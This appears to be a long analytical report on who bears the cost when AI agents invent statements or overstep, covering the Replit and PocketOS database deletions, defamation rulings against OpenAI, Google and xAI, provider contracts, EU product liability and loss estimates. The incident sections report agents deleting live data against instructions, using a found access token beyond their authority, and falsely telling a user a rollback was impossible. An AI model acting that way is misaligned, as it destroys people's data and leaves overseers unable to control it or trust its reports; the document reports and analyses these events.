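The curl release of 14 October fixed 24 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. The most serious one let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though only under strict conditions, according to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026). It is unclear whether AI found that flaw.

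### What the Replit agent reported

Curl's maintainers could test a false report against their own code, but a person who has handed a whole system over to an agent may have only the agent's account of what happened.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit. Replit's AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in plain language. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted a live database. According to Tom's Hardware, when he asked about the deletion, the agent confirmed it and listed the instructions it had broken.

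The deletion itself broke Lemkin's rules but involved no false statement, like the shop agent's refund of €400 when its limit is €100. The false statements were about the state of the system before and after the deletion.

One of these could have made the loss permanent. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually anyway. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said the company had backups. A less persistent customer might have believed the agent and spent weeks re-entering the records, or waited until the backups had expired.

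Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the ways to recover the data. Either way, the agent presented a guess as a fact if nothing it had looked up showed that a rollback was impossible. The public accounts do not show what it had looked up.

Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing reports and user data. SFist (2025) and the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs describe the fabrications as an attempt to cover up the deletion, and the newsletter puts the number of fake user accounts at about 4,000. But the order of events is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that by the end of day eight, before he discovered the deletion, Lemkin was complaining of lies or half-truths in an email the agent had written.

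If the agent created the fake accounts before the deletion, it cannot have done so to hide the deletion. A more ordinary explanation is that the agent was testing the application. Developers often fill an unfinished application with made-up users to see whether its pages work, and a coding agent might do the same without telling anyone. The owner would then see a list of customers who do not exist, even if the agent had nothing to conceal.

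Masad publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable", but the claim about invented records comes from Lemkin. The often-repeated size of the loss, records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, comes from the agent itself, as does the statement that it had "panicked". The agent had just given a false report about rollback, so it is a poor source for either, and the database's logs would be a better one.

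A Replit spokesperson later blamed hallucinations, according to Leo's Lightbulbs. Hallucinations can explain the false reports, but they hardly explain the deletion, since the agent had been clearly told not to change anything.

### PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers, lost its database in April 2026. This case is harder to classify because nobody outside the agent relied on a false statement. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

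A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume with a single command. The volume contained the live database, which disappeared within nine seconds.

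By Crane's account, the agent exceeded its authority. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. But the token permitted the deletion. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, distinguishes an agent's written rules from its access and points out that this agent violated only the rules.

The agent also seems to have acted on an unverified belief. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It had not checked whether the live system used the same volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation.

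The agent's disregard for its instructions explains why it deleted anything, and its wrong guess explains why the deletion was so damaging. If the guess had been right, the agent would have deleted some test data without permission, which would have been annoying but not a disaster. If Crane had asked it to delete the staging volume, the same guess could still have destroyed the live database.

The evidence for the guess is weaker than the evidence for the broken rules. Crane can confirm what he asked for and what his instructions were, but the guess appears only in the agent's later explanation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a "confession" is text generated from the conversation and from patterns in the training data, not a sign of real understanding, so the explanation could also be a confabulation. It does fit the known facts, since the agent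 was working in staging and deleted a production volume. The reasoning the agent produced before it sent the command would be better evidence, but Crane's account does not include it.

If the explanation is accurate, this was what Liu and colleagues call a planning error, in which an agent assumes something that isn't true. Unlike in the other cases, the agent told nobody about the assumption until the data was gone, so checking its messages for false statements would not have revealed the error in time.

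In other incidents, the agent only exceeds its authority. In February 2026, a Meta employee asked an agent from the open-source platform OpenClaw to sort her inbox, and it deleted emails without permission, according to The Verge. Nothing in that account suggests that the agent made anything up.

The damage at PocketOS turned out to be smaller than Crane first thought. He believed his most recent usable backup was three months old, and restored it. His customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of who they were, so he spent the Saturday helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the company's interface. Like Lemkin, Crane had received false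 information about whether he could get his data back, but this time it came from ordinary software.

Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway, and he wrote that he had contacted a lawyer.

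## Can a company shift the blame to the software, its maker or the user?

Crane, not the car rental businesses that lost their bookings, had chosen the suppliers he blamed. Those businesses were PocketOS's customers and might expect PocketOS to compensate them.

A company may argue that the software acted on its own, that it had warned people not to trust the output, or that the provider should pay. Legislators and courts have largely ruled out the first argument. Warnings helped OpenAI in an American case but not Google in a German one. A claim against the provider depends largely on the contract, which the provider usually wrote.

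### "The AI did it"

In *Moffatt*, Rivers rejected the idea that a chatbot could be responsible for its own actions, and two American states have put a similar view into law. In Utah, a company accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement or committed the act at issue. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is broader. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and bars them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

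Neither law creates a new right to compensation. A Californian customer who sues over an invented refund window still has to prove a claim such as negligent misrepresentation. Under AB 316, the shop may still argue that something else caused her loss, that it could not have foreseen the error, or that another company was partly at fault. Foreseeability is probably the most useful of these arguments, but a shop could hardly claim now that it didn't know a support agent might invent a policy. PocketOS could more plausibly say that it did not expect its agent to delete a storage volume.

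Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, took the same position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He objected to language that treats agents like people, because he thinks companies use it to avoid responsibility for results they caused. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for a privacy professionals' association, quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson also said that existing law should be tried before anyone writes new law.

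His comparison works well for an agent that issues a refund because the shop set it up to issue refunds. It works less well for the Replit agent, which deleted a database after its user told it to change nothing. A company can also be responsible for a tool that goes wrong, but the injured person then usually has to show what the company did wrong, such as giving the tool too much access or failing to test it.

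Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now need logs of who authorised each task, what the agent was permitted to do and which limits applied, and calls this a de facto federal standard. That seems premature, since a remark at a conference is not binding, but a company under investigation would certainly want such logs. By the end of September the FTC had opened a formal inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, after incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments.

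A version of "the AI did it" can still work when a law requires intent. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that such laws are poorly suited to agents. If an agent breaks into a system that no employee told it to enter, the company can truthfully say that no person intended the break-in. But most of the claims in this area, including Moffatt's, do not require intent.

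Delaware might one day give the argument a firmer basis. In July 2026, state officials presented a plan for a new legal structure, the AIC, that would grant corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously (Claims Journal, 2026). The owner of such a firm could accurately say that a separate legal person had made the false statement, as owners can already say about a subsidiary. A customer's main concern would be whether the AIC had enough money to pay her.

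### The warning that helped OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation over a false claim ChatGPT made about him. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he gave it. After Riehl asked more questions, it wrote that the lawsuit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. The lawsuit was not against Walters. Riehl disproved the claim within about 90 minutes and never published it, according to the ABA Journal.

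Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, for three reasons. First, a false statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact, and she found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have done so. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* explains that the lawsuit was newer than the information ChatGPT had access to, and that ChatGPT had displayed warnings about hallucinations. Riehl also knew from experience that it made things up. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that he admitted he had not believed the output.

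Cason also found that Walters had not proved fault. Under American law, a public figure suing for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Cason wrote that Walters had "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false, as quoted by AEI, a think tank. Walters could not prove ordinary carelessness either. OpenAI had presented evidence of what it called industry-leading efforts to reduce hallucinations, and the judge again counted its warnings in its favour, according to the Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights*.

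The third reason was that Walters conceded he had suffered no harm. Harm seems unlikely, since Riehl did not believe the story and never published it.

Each reason would have been enough to decide the case, so the ruling doesn't establish how much protection a warning gives on its own. Riehl was also unusually well prepared, because he had the real complaint and a professional habit of checking. Someone who asks a chatbot about a builder before hiring him has neither. The Daily Journal describes the decision as limited to its unique facts, but also suggests that a developer that works to reduce errors and warns users may not be liable for isolated mistakes.

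### Why Google had to answer for its AI Overviews

A year later, a German court considered what warnings and links meant for someone who had never agreed to them. Google's AI Overviews are short texts that a language model writes in response to a search, with links to web pages. On 20 January 2026, a search for the Munich publishing group behind the online shop Verlagshaus24, with the German word for a scam, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and connected it to companies accused of "subscription traps", in which people sign up for paid subscriptions without realising it. Six days later, an overview added that the publisher billed people on the basis of phone calls that never took place. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word for a scam to the search.

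The publisher had no connection with those companies. The first source in both overviews was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The model had apparently merged several businesses into one.

The publisher and a subsidiary asked the Munich regional court for an injunction. On 28 May 2026, the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

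Most of the argument concerned whose statements these were. German courts treat the operator of an ordinary search engine leniently because it only helps people find what others have written. The operator must act once someone points out an obvious violation, but it doesn't have to check every page in advance. Google argued that an overview did the same thing as ordinary search, since it displayed third parties' information automatically.

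The court disagreed and gave several reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews answered the question in their own words. They also used headings, such as typical features of the scam and what the reader should do about it, to give the material a structure that none of the linked pages had. The court put the most weight on claims that appeared on none of those pages, including the publisher's supposed link to the other companies. Google could hardly be passing on that claim, because nobody else had made it. The court also noted that Google had introduced the AI and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

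The publisher could not sue the law firm, because the firm's article was about someone else. If Google had not been responsible for the invented claim either, the publisher would have had almost nobody to sue. The court called this a gap in legal protection and counted it as another reason not to treat an overview like a list of links.

The Munich court also explained why the earlier decisions of Germany's highest civil court did not help Google. Those judges had worried that no search engine could vet the whole web, and that people could not use the internet sensibly without search engines. The Munich court pointed out that Google can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and that people can find their way around the web with just the links.

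The court also held Google responsible for accusations that might have come from customer reviews rather than being invented, such as the complaint that nobody answered the phone. Google had turned the reviews into its own statements and could not show that those statements were true. A company therefore can't assume it is safe just because its agent can cite a source. If the agent restates an anonymous review as fact, the company may have to prove it is true.

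### Why users' ability to check did not matter

At the hearing, Google argued that users can follow the links and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it excused the false statement. A speaker normally remains liable for a falsehood even if further research would expose it.

The judges compared an overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts have long recognised that some people read only the headline, so a publisher is liable for a headline that is false on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. An overview is also complete in itself, and the ones in this case gave no sign that they might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to open the links. The court added that overviews would be much less useful than Google claimed if everyone distrusted them and checked each link.

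That last argument applies to many other AI products. If a shop installs a refund assistant so that customers don't have to read the policy, it contradicts that purpose when it later argues that they should have read it. A more specific warning might work better than "AI can make mistakes", which doesn't help customers tell true statements from false ones. For example, the shop could write "This assistant can't approve refunds. Only our returns page is binding", so that customers know which statements to distrust and where to find the right answer. Even that might not be enough, since Air Canada lost although its chatbot had linked to the correct rule.

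*Walters* and the Munich case conflict less than they appear to, because the courts considered different readers. A defamation court in Georgia asks what the reader believed, and Riehl did not believe the output. The Munich court considered the many unknown people who might search for the publisher. A warning can prepare readers for an error without helping the person the error is about, though neither court needed to discuss that limit in general terms.

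Another difference is that Walters wanted compensation, which required him to prove fault, while the publishers wanted Google to stop. A German court can order someone to stop making an unlawful statement without deciding whether they were careless. If the publishers ask for damages, they will have to prove intent or negligence, and Google could then present the kind of evidence about its precautions that helped OpenAI.

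### How settled is the German position?

The Munich decision is an interim injunction, a temporary order that protects someone until a court can examine the dispute fully. The publishers had to make their facts credible, not fully prove them. The court rejected part of their request and allowed the claim that they worked with a debt collection company, because it is not very damaging and they had not shown it to be false. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs.

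Google announced that it would appeal and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content*. No appeal ruling seems to have become public by early December 2026.

The court's test for whether a false claim might be repeated could be hard for any AI company to satisfy. By the time of the hearing, Google no longer showed the disputed texts, and its newer overviews told people not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again. The operator of a language model can filter out a particular sentence but, unlike a newspaper, would find it hard to guarantee that no rewording will ever appear.

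An earlier ruling from Hamburg also held a company responsible for its chatbot's claim. In August 2025, the X account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association that takes no state funding. In September, LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI not to repeat the claim. The court reasoned that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account. It rejected the idea that people discount what Grok writes because it is an AI, and noted that Grok describes its answers as based on facts, which would make users trust them more.

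A company that advertises its agent as accurate could therefore weaken its own disclaimer. But the Hamburg order is only three pages long, and the judges issued it without a hearing. xAI had the chance to comment but submitted nothing on whether the claim was true. The main proceedings were still pending when heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported the order. Grok's reply was also a public post, which is more like a publication than a private chat is.

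A Berlin court reached a different result four days after the Munich decision, when it rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results. It reasoned that users understand such texts as summaries of other people's websites and that the search engine only supplies the technical framework. The law firm Grünecker thinks this reflects how AI search works more closely than the Munich approach does (*AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026).

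The two decisions are compatible because the Berlin case raised a different legal question, whether the summaries were the operator's own commercial communication. The description of what users understand is harder to reconcile, and it is weakest for confabulations. A user may well think she is reading a summary of other websites, but if none of them contains the claim, she is mistaken, and the company's product caused the mistake.

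A Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the case because the text was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

### After somebody complains

The Munich court considered whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint, but left the question open because the publishers had complained. Their lawyer wrote to Google and emailed it on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

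The court did decide that after a complaint a company has to compare the text with its sources, not just correct obvious violations. Grünecker suspects this requirement may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the text is. Much smaller companies can make the same check. A shop can't read every conversation its assistant has, but when a customer sends a screenshot of an invented refund rule, somebody can compare it with the policy in a minute.

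Complaints may also help claimants in the United States, where actual malice is otherwise very hard to prove against an AI company. Nobody at OpenAI knew what ChatGPT would write about Walters. But once someone has told a company about a particular falsehood, its claim that it did not know is less convincing.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is testing this in a lawsuit against Google in Delaware. By his account, a Google chatbot falsely tied him to a white supremacist in 2023. He complained publicly on X that December, and a Google employee contacted him. She wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help him and had resigned. His lawyers sent Google letters in July and August 2025. The 22 outputs he is suing over all appeared after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October. They include claims that he committed rape, has a criminal record and abused an ex-wife who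 does not exist. Google does not argue that any of them are true.

On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck. At that stage, a Delaware judge has to assume that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that. She noted that she did not know which statements the lawyers' letters had identified. This could matter later, because a complaint about one false story would not necessarily give Google notice of the next.

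Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot, which he alleges "admitted" to showing false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google replied that he can't say its AI habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on it for this number. Google seems right. A language model normally has no access to a count of other users' conversations, so the figure is probably made up too. Google's records would be a better source, and Starbuck can now ask for them. He also alleges that two people approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI.

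The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric may have the most concrete evidence of harm. It sued Google in March 2025 because an AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. Customers cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Wolf River wants more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026. If it goes to trial, the judge won't be able to reject the claim on the grounds Cason used, that no reader believed the output and nobody suffered a loss.

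### What a deployer can recover from its provider

In these cases, the company that made the AI also presented its output to the public. Most businesses instead buy a model or finished agent from someone else. When their customers sue them, they want the provider to pay.

Whether a company can shift liability to its AI provider depends largely on their contract. Terms vary and large buyers can negotiate, but standard terms for AI services tend to be similar. The provider does not promise accurate output and makes the customer responsible for checking it. It excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps its total liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months.

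Suppose the shop pays its provider €500 a month, and its agent tells 300 customers that they have 60 days to return a €200 coat. If the shop honours the promise to all of them, it pays out €60,000. Under such a cap it could recover at most €6,000, and only if it could show that the provider had broken the contract. That would be difficult if the provider never promised accurate answers. The cap does not bind the customers, because they did not sign the contract, so the shop must cover at least €54,000 itself unless it has insurance that pays.

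Several large providers offer their business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. These indemnities typically cover claims that the model's output infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. They do not usually cover a claim from one of the business's own customers who relied on a refund window the model invented. Some contracts also require the deployer to indemnify the provider against claims that arise from how the deployer used the model.

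Providers have an understandable reason to insist on these terms. A provider sells the same model to a shop and a hospital for the same price per word, and it can't know what a false sentence would cost each of them. The shop does know, and it can limit what the agent may promise, but it can't retrain the model or find out why it guesses. If the provider's liability is always capped at a year's fees, deployers bear most of the cost of errors that only the provider can reduce at the source. Competition may put some pressure on providers to reduce these errors, since a deployer can switch to a model that guesses less often.

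The cap does not always protect a provider. Many legal systems don't let a company exclude liability for deliberate harm, and some also restrict standard terms between businesses. A provider that hid a known defect would be in a much weaker position than one whose model simply made something up.

The injured customer would probably find it hard to sue the provider instead of the shop. She has no contract with the provider, and outside contract law, courts are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, but she would have to show that the provider itself owed her a duty of care. Air Canada owed Moffatt that duty as the seller of the flights, but any outside company that supplied its software sold Moffatt nothing. In the Hangzhou case, the provider dealt with the user directly but still won because its warnings and safeguards met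 the court's standard of care.

### The EU's new product liability rules

From 9 December 2026, it will be easier to sue a software company in the European Union for some kinds of harm. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability in its terms, so the usual cap would not protect it.

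The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, however. It compensates people, not companies, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss does not trigger liability under it. Most of the harm that invented statements have caused so far is therefore outside it:

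| What happens | Is the loss covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A customer misses the real refund deadline and loses €200 | No | The loss is purely financial |
| An agent deletes a car rental company's bookings | No | A company can't claim, and the data was for professional use |
| A search summary falsely calls a publisher a fraud | No | Harm to a company's reputation is not on the list |
| A home user's agent deletes her family photos | Probably, if she can prove a defect | The data was private |
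| A hardware shop's assistant invents unsafe wiring instructions and a customer is injured | Uncertain | Injury is covered, but false advice may not count as a defective product |

The last row involves an old distinction between products and information. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended putting grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the paper it was printed on. The new directive excludes information from the definition of a product but includes software. A language model is software whose main output is information, so a provider could argue that the program worked as designed and only the advice was wrong. The injured customer would reply that a program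 that makes up wiring instructions is defective. No court has had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

People with purely financial losses can still rely on national contract and negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Whose agent is it?

In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, which would settle most of these disputes. A company is liable for inaccurate summaries by writers it hires and is bound by contracts its human agents sign. If AI were an exception, companies would have another reason to replace people with software, because doing so would relieve them of responsibility for mistakes.

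They cite the Munich decision in support, including the court's description of the AI feature as above all an expression of Google's business activities. The court used those words for a narrower purpose, to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation. It gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion. The part of the judgment that makes Google responsible better supports their argument.

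An employer is usually liable for an employee's careless mistake, even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, records of thorough testing, which might have helped Air Canada, would not protect a shop. But an employer is not automatically liable for an employee's honest and reasonable mistake. Software can't be reasonable or careless, so courts would need another test. They could ask whether a careful employee with the same information would have made the same statement. A careful employee who could not find the refund policy would not have made one up, so the shop would be liable if its agent invented a 60-day policy. It might not be liable if the agent repeated an outdated page from the shop's own database.

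Schneier and Sanders accept that many uses of agents might stop being profitable under such a rule. They estimate that Google's overviews contain 16,000 errors a second, based on more than five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. The real number must be lower, because not every search produces an overview, as the estimate assumes. They also concede that most of the errors are harmless. The Hangzhou court had a similar worry and chose a lenient standard instead.

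Ferguson is often closer to Schneier and Sanders than his reputation as a sceptic of AI regulation suggests. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that the agency was stretching its powers if it penalised a developer merely because others could use a general-purpose tool to deceive. Under his leadership, the FTC cancelled the Rytr order by the end of 2025. That is consistent with his September 2026 remarks about tools, since in both cases he looks first to the user.

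But the reasoning in the Rytr dissent does not fully apply to confabulation. Someone who generates fake reviews has chosen to deceive, so it makes sense to blame the user before the toolmaker. When a support agent invents a refund policy, the falsehood comes from the model, and the shop did not want it and may have instructed the agent to avoid it. A rule that holds only the user responsible would protect the provider when its product contributed most to the error.

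Both approaches are harder to apply when the customer also uses an agent. Schneier and Sanders mention a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that make purchases for people, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want. If whoever deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, that may be the customer, since she switched it on and gave it the task. Suppose her agent asks the shop for a refund and invents the claim that the coat arrived damaged. Under a strict version of the principle, she would be responsible for a false statement she never saw and could not have prevented. AB 316 could have a similar effect, because it covers anyone who used the AI and makes no exception for consumers.

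Schneier and Sanders would presumably want Visa to answer for at least some of these errors, but their principle doesn't explain why. A better reason would be that Visa and OpenAI can test the agent on thousands of purchases and spread the cost of its mistakes over all their customers, while a single customer can do neither. The same reasoning would apply to a small shop that rents its refund assistant from a large provider. The shop can write clear policies and limit refunds, but it has little more influence over the model than its customers do.

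## What do these errors cost, and will insurers pay?

The shop that honours an invented refund window for 300 customers can recover little of the €60,000 from its AI provider. It can treat the rest as a running cost or try to insure against such losses. Either way, it needs to know how large they usually are, and there is little good evidence.

### Five kinds of cost

| Cost | Documented figures | What is missing |
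|---|---|---|
| Compensation and refunds | C$650.88 in damages for Moffatt; part of Deloitte's A$440,000 fee | Private settlements |
| Penalties | A median of $3,000 in the American lawyer cases that list a sum | Penalties outside the courts |
| Repair work | Up to 12 hours of staff time on one false report to curl | The cost of the Meta, Replit and PocketOS incidents |
| Lost customers | None that anyone has verified | The number of cancellations at Cursor |
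| Checking | Hours that employees report in surveys | How much of that time fabrication causes |

The first two rows have the best figures because courts publish their decisions. The sums are small, but the public record may leave out the worst cases because large companies can settle expensive disputes before a judge sees them.

Lost business could be much more expensive. Wolf River, the solar company suing Google over cancelled contracts, wants at least $110 million, but no court has examined that figure. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* reports that Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made a mistake in a demonstration. That was a fall in the share price, not money Google had to pay, and investors may have been reacting to doubts about its whole position in AI.

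Checking differs from the other costs because companies pay for it even when the output is correct. According to BriefGlance's *The Hidden Cost of AI* (2026), more than 70% of marketers surveyed by the agency NP Digital spent one to five hours a week checking AI output. Over a third said AI errors had reached the public anyway. Some of this checking would happen without AI, since careful editors also check what people write.

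### Where the $67.4 billion comes from

Many articles put the global cost of AI hallucinations in 2024 at $67.4 billion, but they disagree about who calculated it. UD's *What Is AI Hallucination?* (2026), a guide for business owners in Hong Kong, credits the company Suprmind. Parekh's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* credits Four Dots, which in turn credits the website AllAboutAI. Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* cites research by the entrepreneur Nova Spivack, who also took the number from AllAboutAI in *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (2025).

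The figure traces back to AllAboutAI's *AI Hallucination Report 2025*. Spivack calls the losses "documented" but gives no sample, list of companies or calculation. The figure has spread without a method that readers could check, so it is unsuitable for budget planning.

The $67.4 billion total is also hard to reconcile with a figure that often appears beside it, ViviScape's cost of about $14,200 per employee per year for checking AI output. At that price, fewer than five million employees would account for the whole total, and far more people than that used AI at work in 2024. UD's guide says the total includes checking time as well as wrong decisions, legal disputes and damage to reputations, so the two figures can hardly both be right. ViviScape nevertheless gives a projection of $112 billion for 2025.

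### What companies report in surveys

The most prominent survey, by EY (2025), questioned 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September 2025. Of these, 99% reported that their organisations had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. EY estimates the average loss at $4.4 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025), every respondent had some responsibility for AI and every organisation had annual revenue of more than $1 billion, so the average is a poor guide to what a small business might lose.

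It also includes much more than fabrication. In EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, the most common problems were breaches of AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased output (53%). Legal liability was less common. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* explains that the sustainability problem among the 100 British firms in the sample was high energy use. If high electricity bills count as losses from AI risk, it isn't surprising that nearly every firm had such losses. EY also sells advice on managing these risks.

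Other surveys used vaguer questions. BriefGlance cites a McKinsey survey from November 2025 in which 51% of organisations using AI had experienced a negative consequence, though not necessarily a financial one. According to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the insurance broker Gallagher found in 2026 that one in five insurance professionals had clients with AI-related losses. The share of clients with losses could be much lower, because a broker with 200 clients could answer yes if only one had a loss.

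None of these surveys isolates the cost of invented statements.

### What incident databases miss

A shop might instead look for real cases in a public collection such as the AI Incident Database. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, covering AI failures of every kind, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford figures quoted in EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*. Charlotin counted more than 362 court decisions about legal filings in the first quarter of 2026 alone, so a general database evidently includes only a small part of what happens.

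*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into an AI incident database as a funnel. Somebody first has to recognise that AI caused the harm, and then the information has to reach a person who reports it. An invented refund rule can go unrecorded because the customer believes it, or because she complains and gets her money back on condition that she keeps quiet. Errors inside a company are even less likely to appear. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that employees may hide their use of AI if their employer has not approved it.

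The cases that get reported tend to be dramatic and involve well-known names. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (January 2025) found that Tesla, Facebook and Google were the three most frequent deployers in the AI Incident Database. The entries come almost entirely from English-language media, and a single keen volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how serious an incident was.

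The databases rarely list costs, and companies' official filings don't supply the missing figures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to the US securities regulator. Where a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost it nothing or caused a loss it did not report.

### Estimating the routine loss

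A company can make a better estimate from its own records:

expected loss = volume × fabrication rate × share relied on × loss per case

Suppose an airline's support agent has 100,000 conversations a month. It invents a term in 1% of them, 20% of the customers who hear an invented term rely on it, and each of those loses C$650, about what Moffatt was awarded. The expected loss is then

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × C$650 = C$130,000 a month

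or C$1.30 per conversation. Halving any one of the four numbers halves the result, so a company that can't improve its model could save as much by making customers less likely to rely on a wrong answer.

The volume is easy to find, but the other numbers are harder to get. A benchmark's hallucination rate can't replace the 1%, so the company would have to check a random sample of its own conversations against its policies. It could estimate reliance from what customers did next, such as whether they bought a ticket soon after the conversation.

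The C$130,000 is also the customers' loss, and the company may pay much less. Moffatt pursued a refund for months and then went to a tribunal, which most people would not do over a few hundred dollars. If one customer in ten demands compensation, the airline pays C$13,000 and the other customers bear the remaining C$117,000, although some of them may then switch airlines.

### When the average misleads

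If the 1,000 inventions in a month happen independently, the airline's total loss is quite predictable. Nearly always, between about 170 and 230 of them will be costly, and the airline will lose between C$110,000 and C$150,000.

Now suppose the agent makes errors only when a faulty update replaces its copy of the refund policy, which happens in one month out of 100. In that month it gives all 100,000 customers the same invented rule. Over the 100 months, the fabrication rate is still 1% and the average loss is still C$130,000 a month, but the airline loses the entire C$13 million in a single month. A manager who looked at three years of records would probably see no losses and conclude that the agent was harmless.

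*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer where one badly adjusted AI camera can approve a whole run of defective products. The company then faces thousands of identical claims instead of one.

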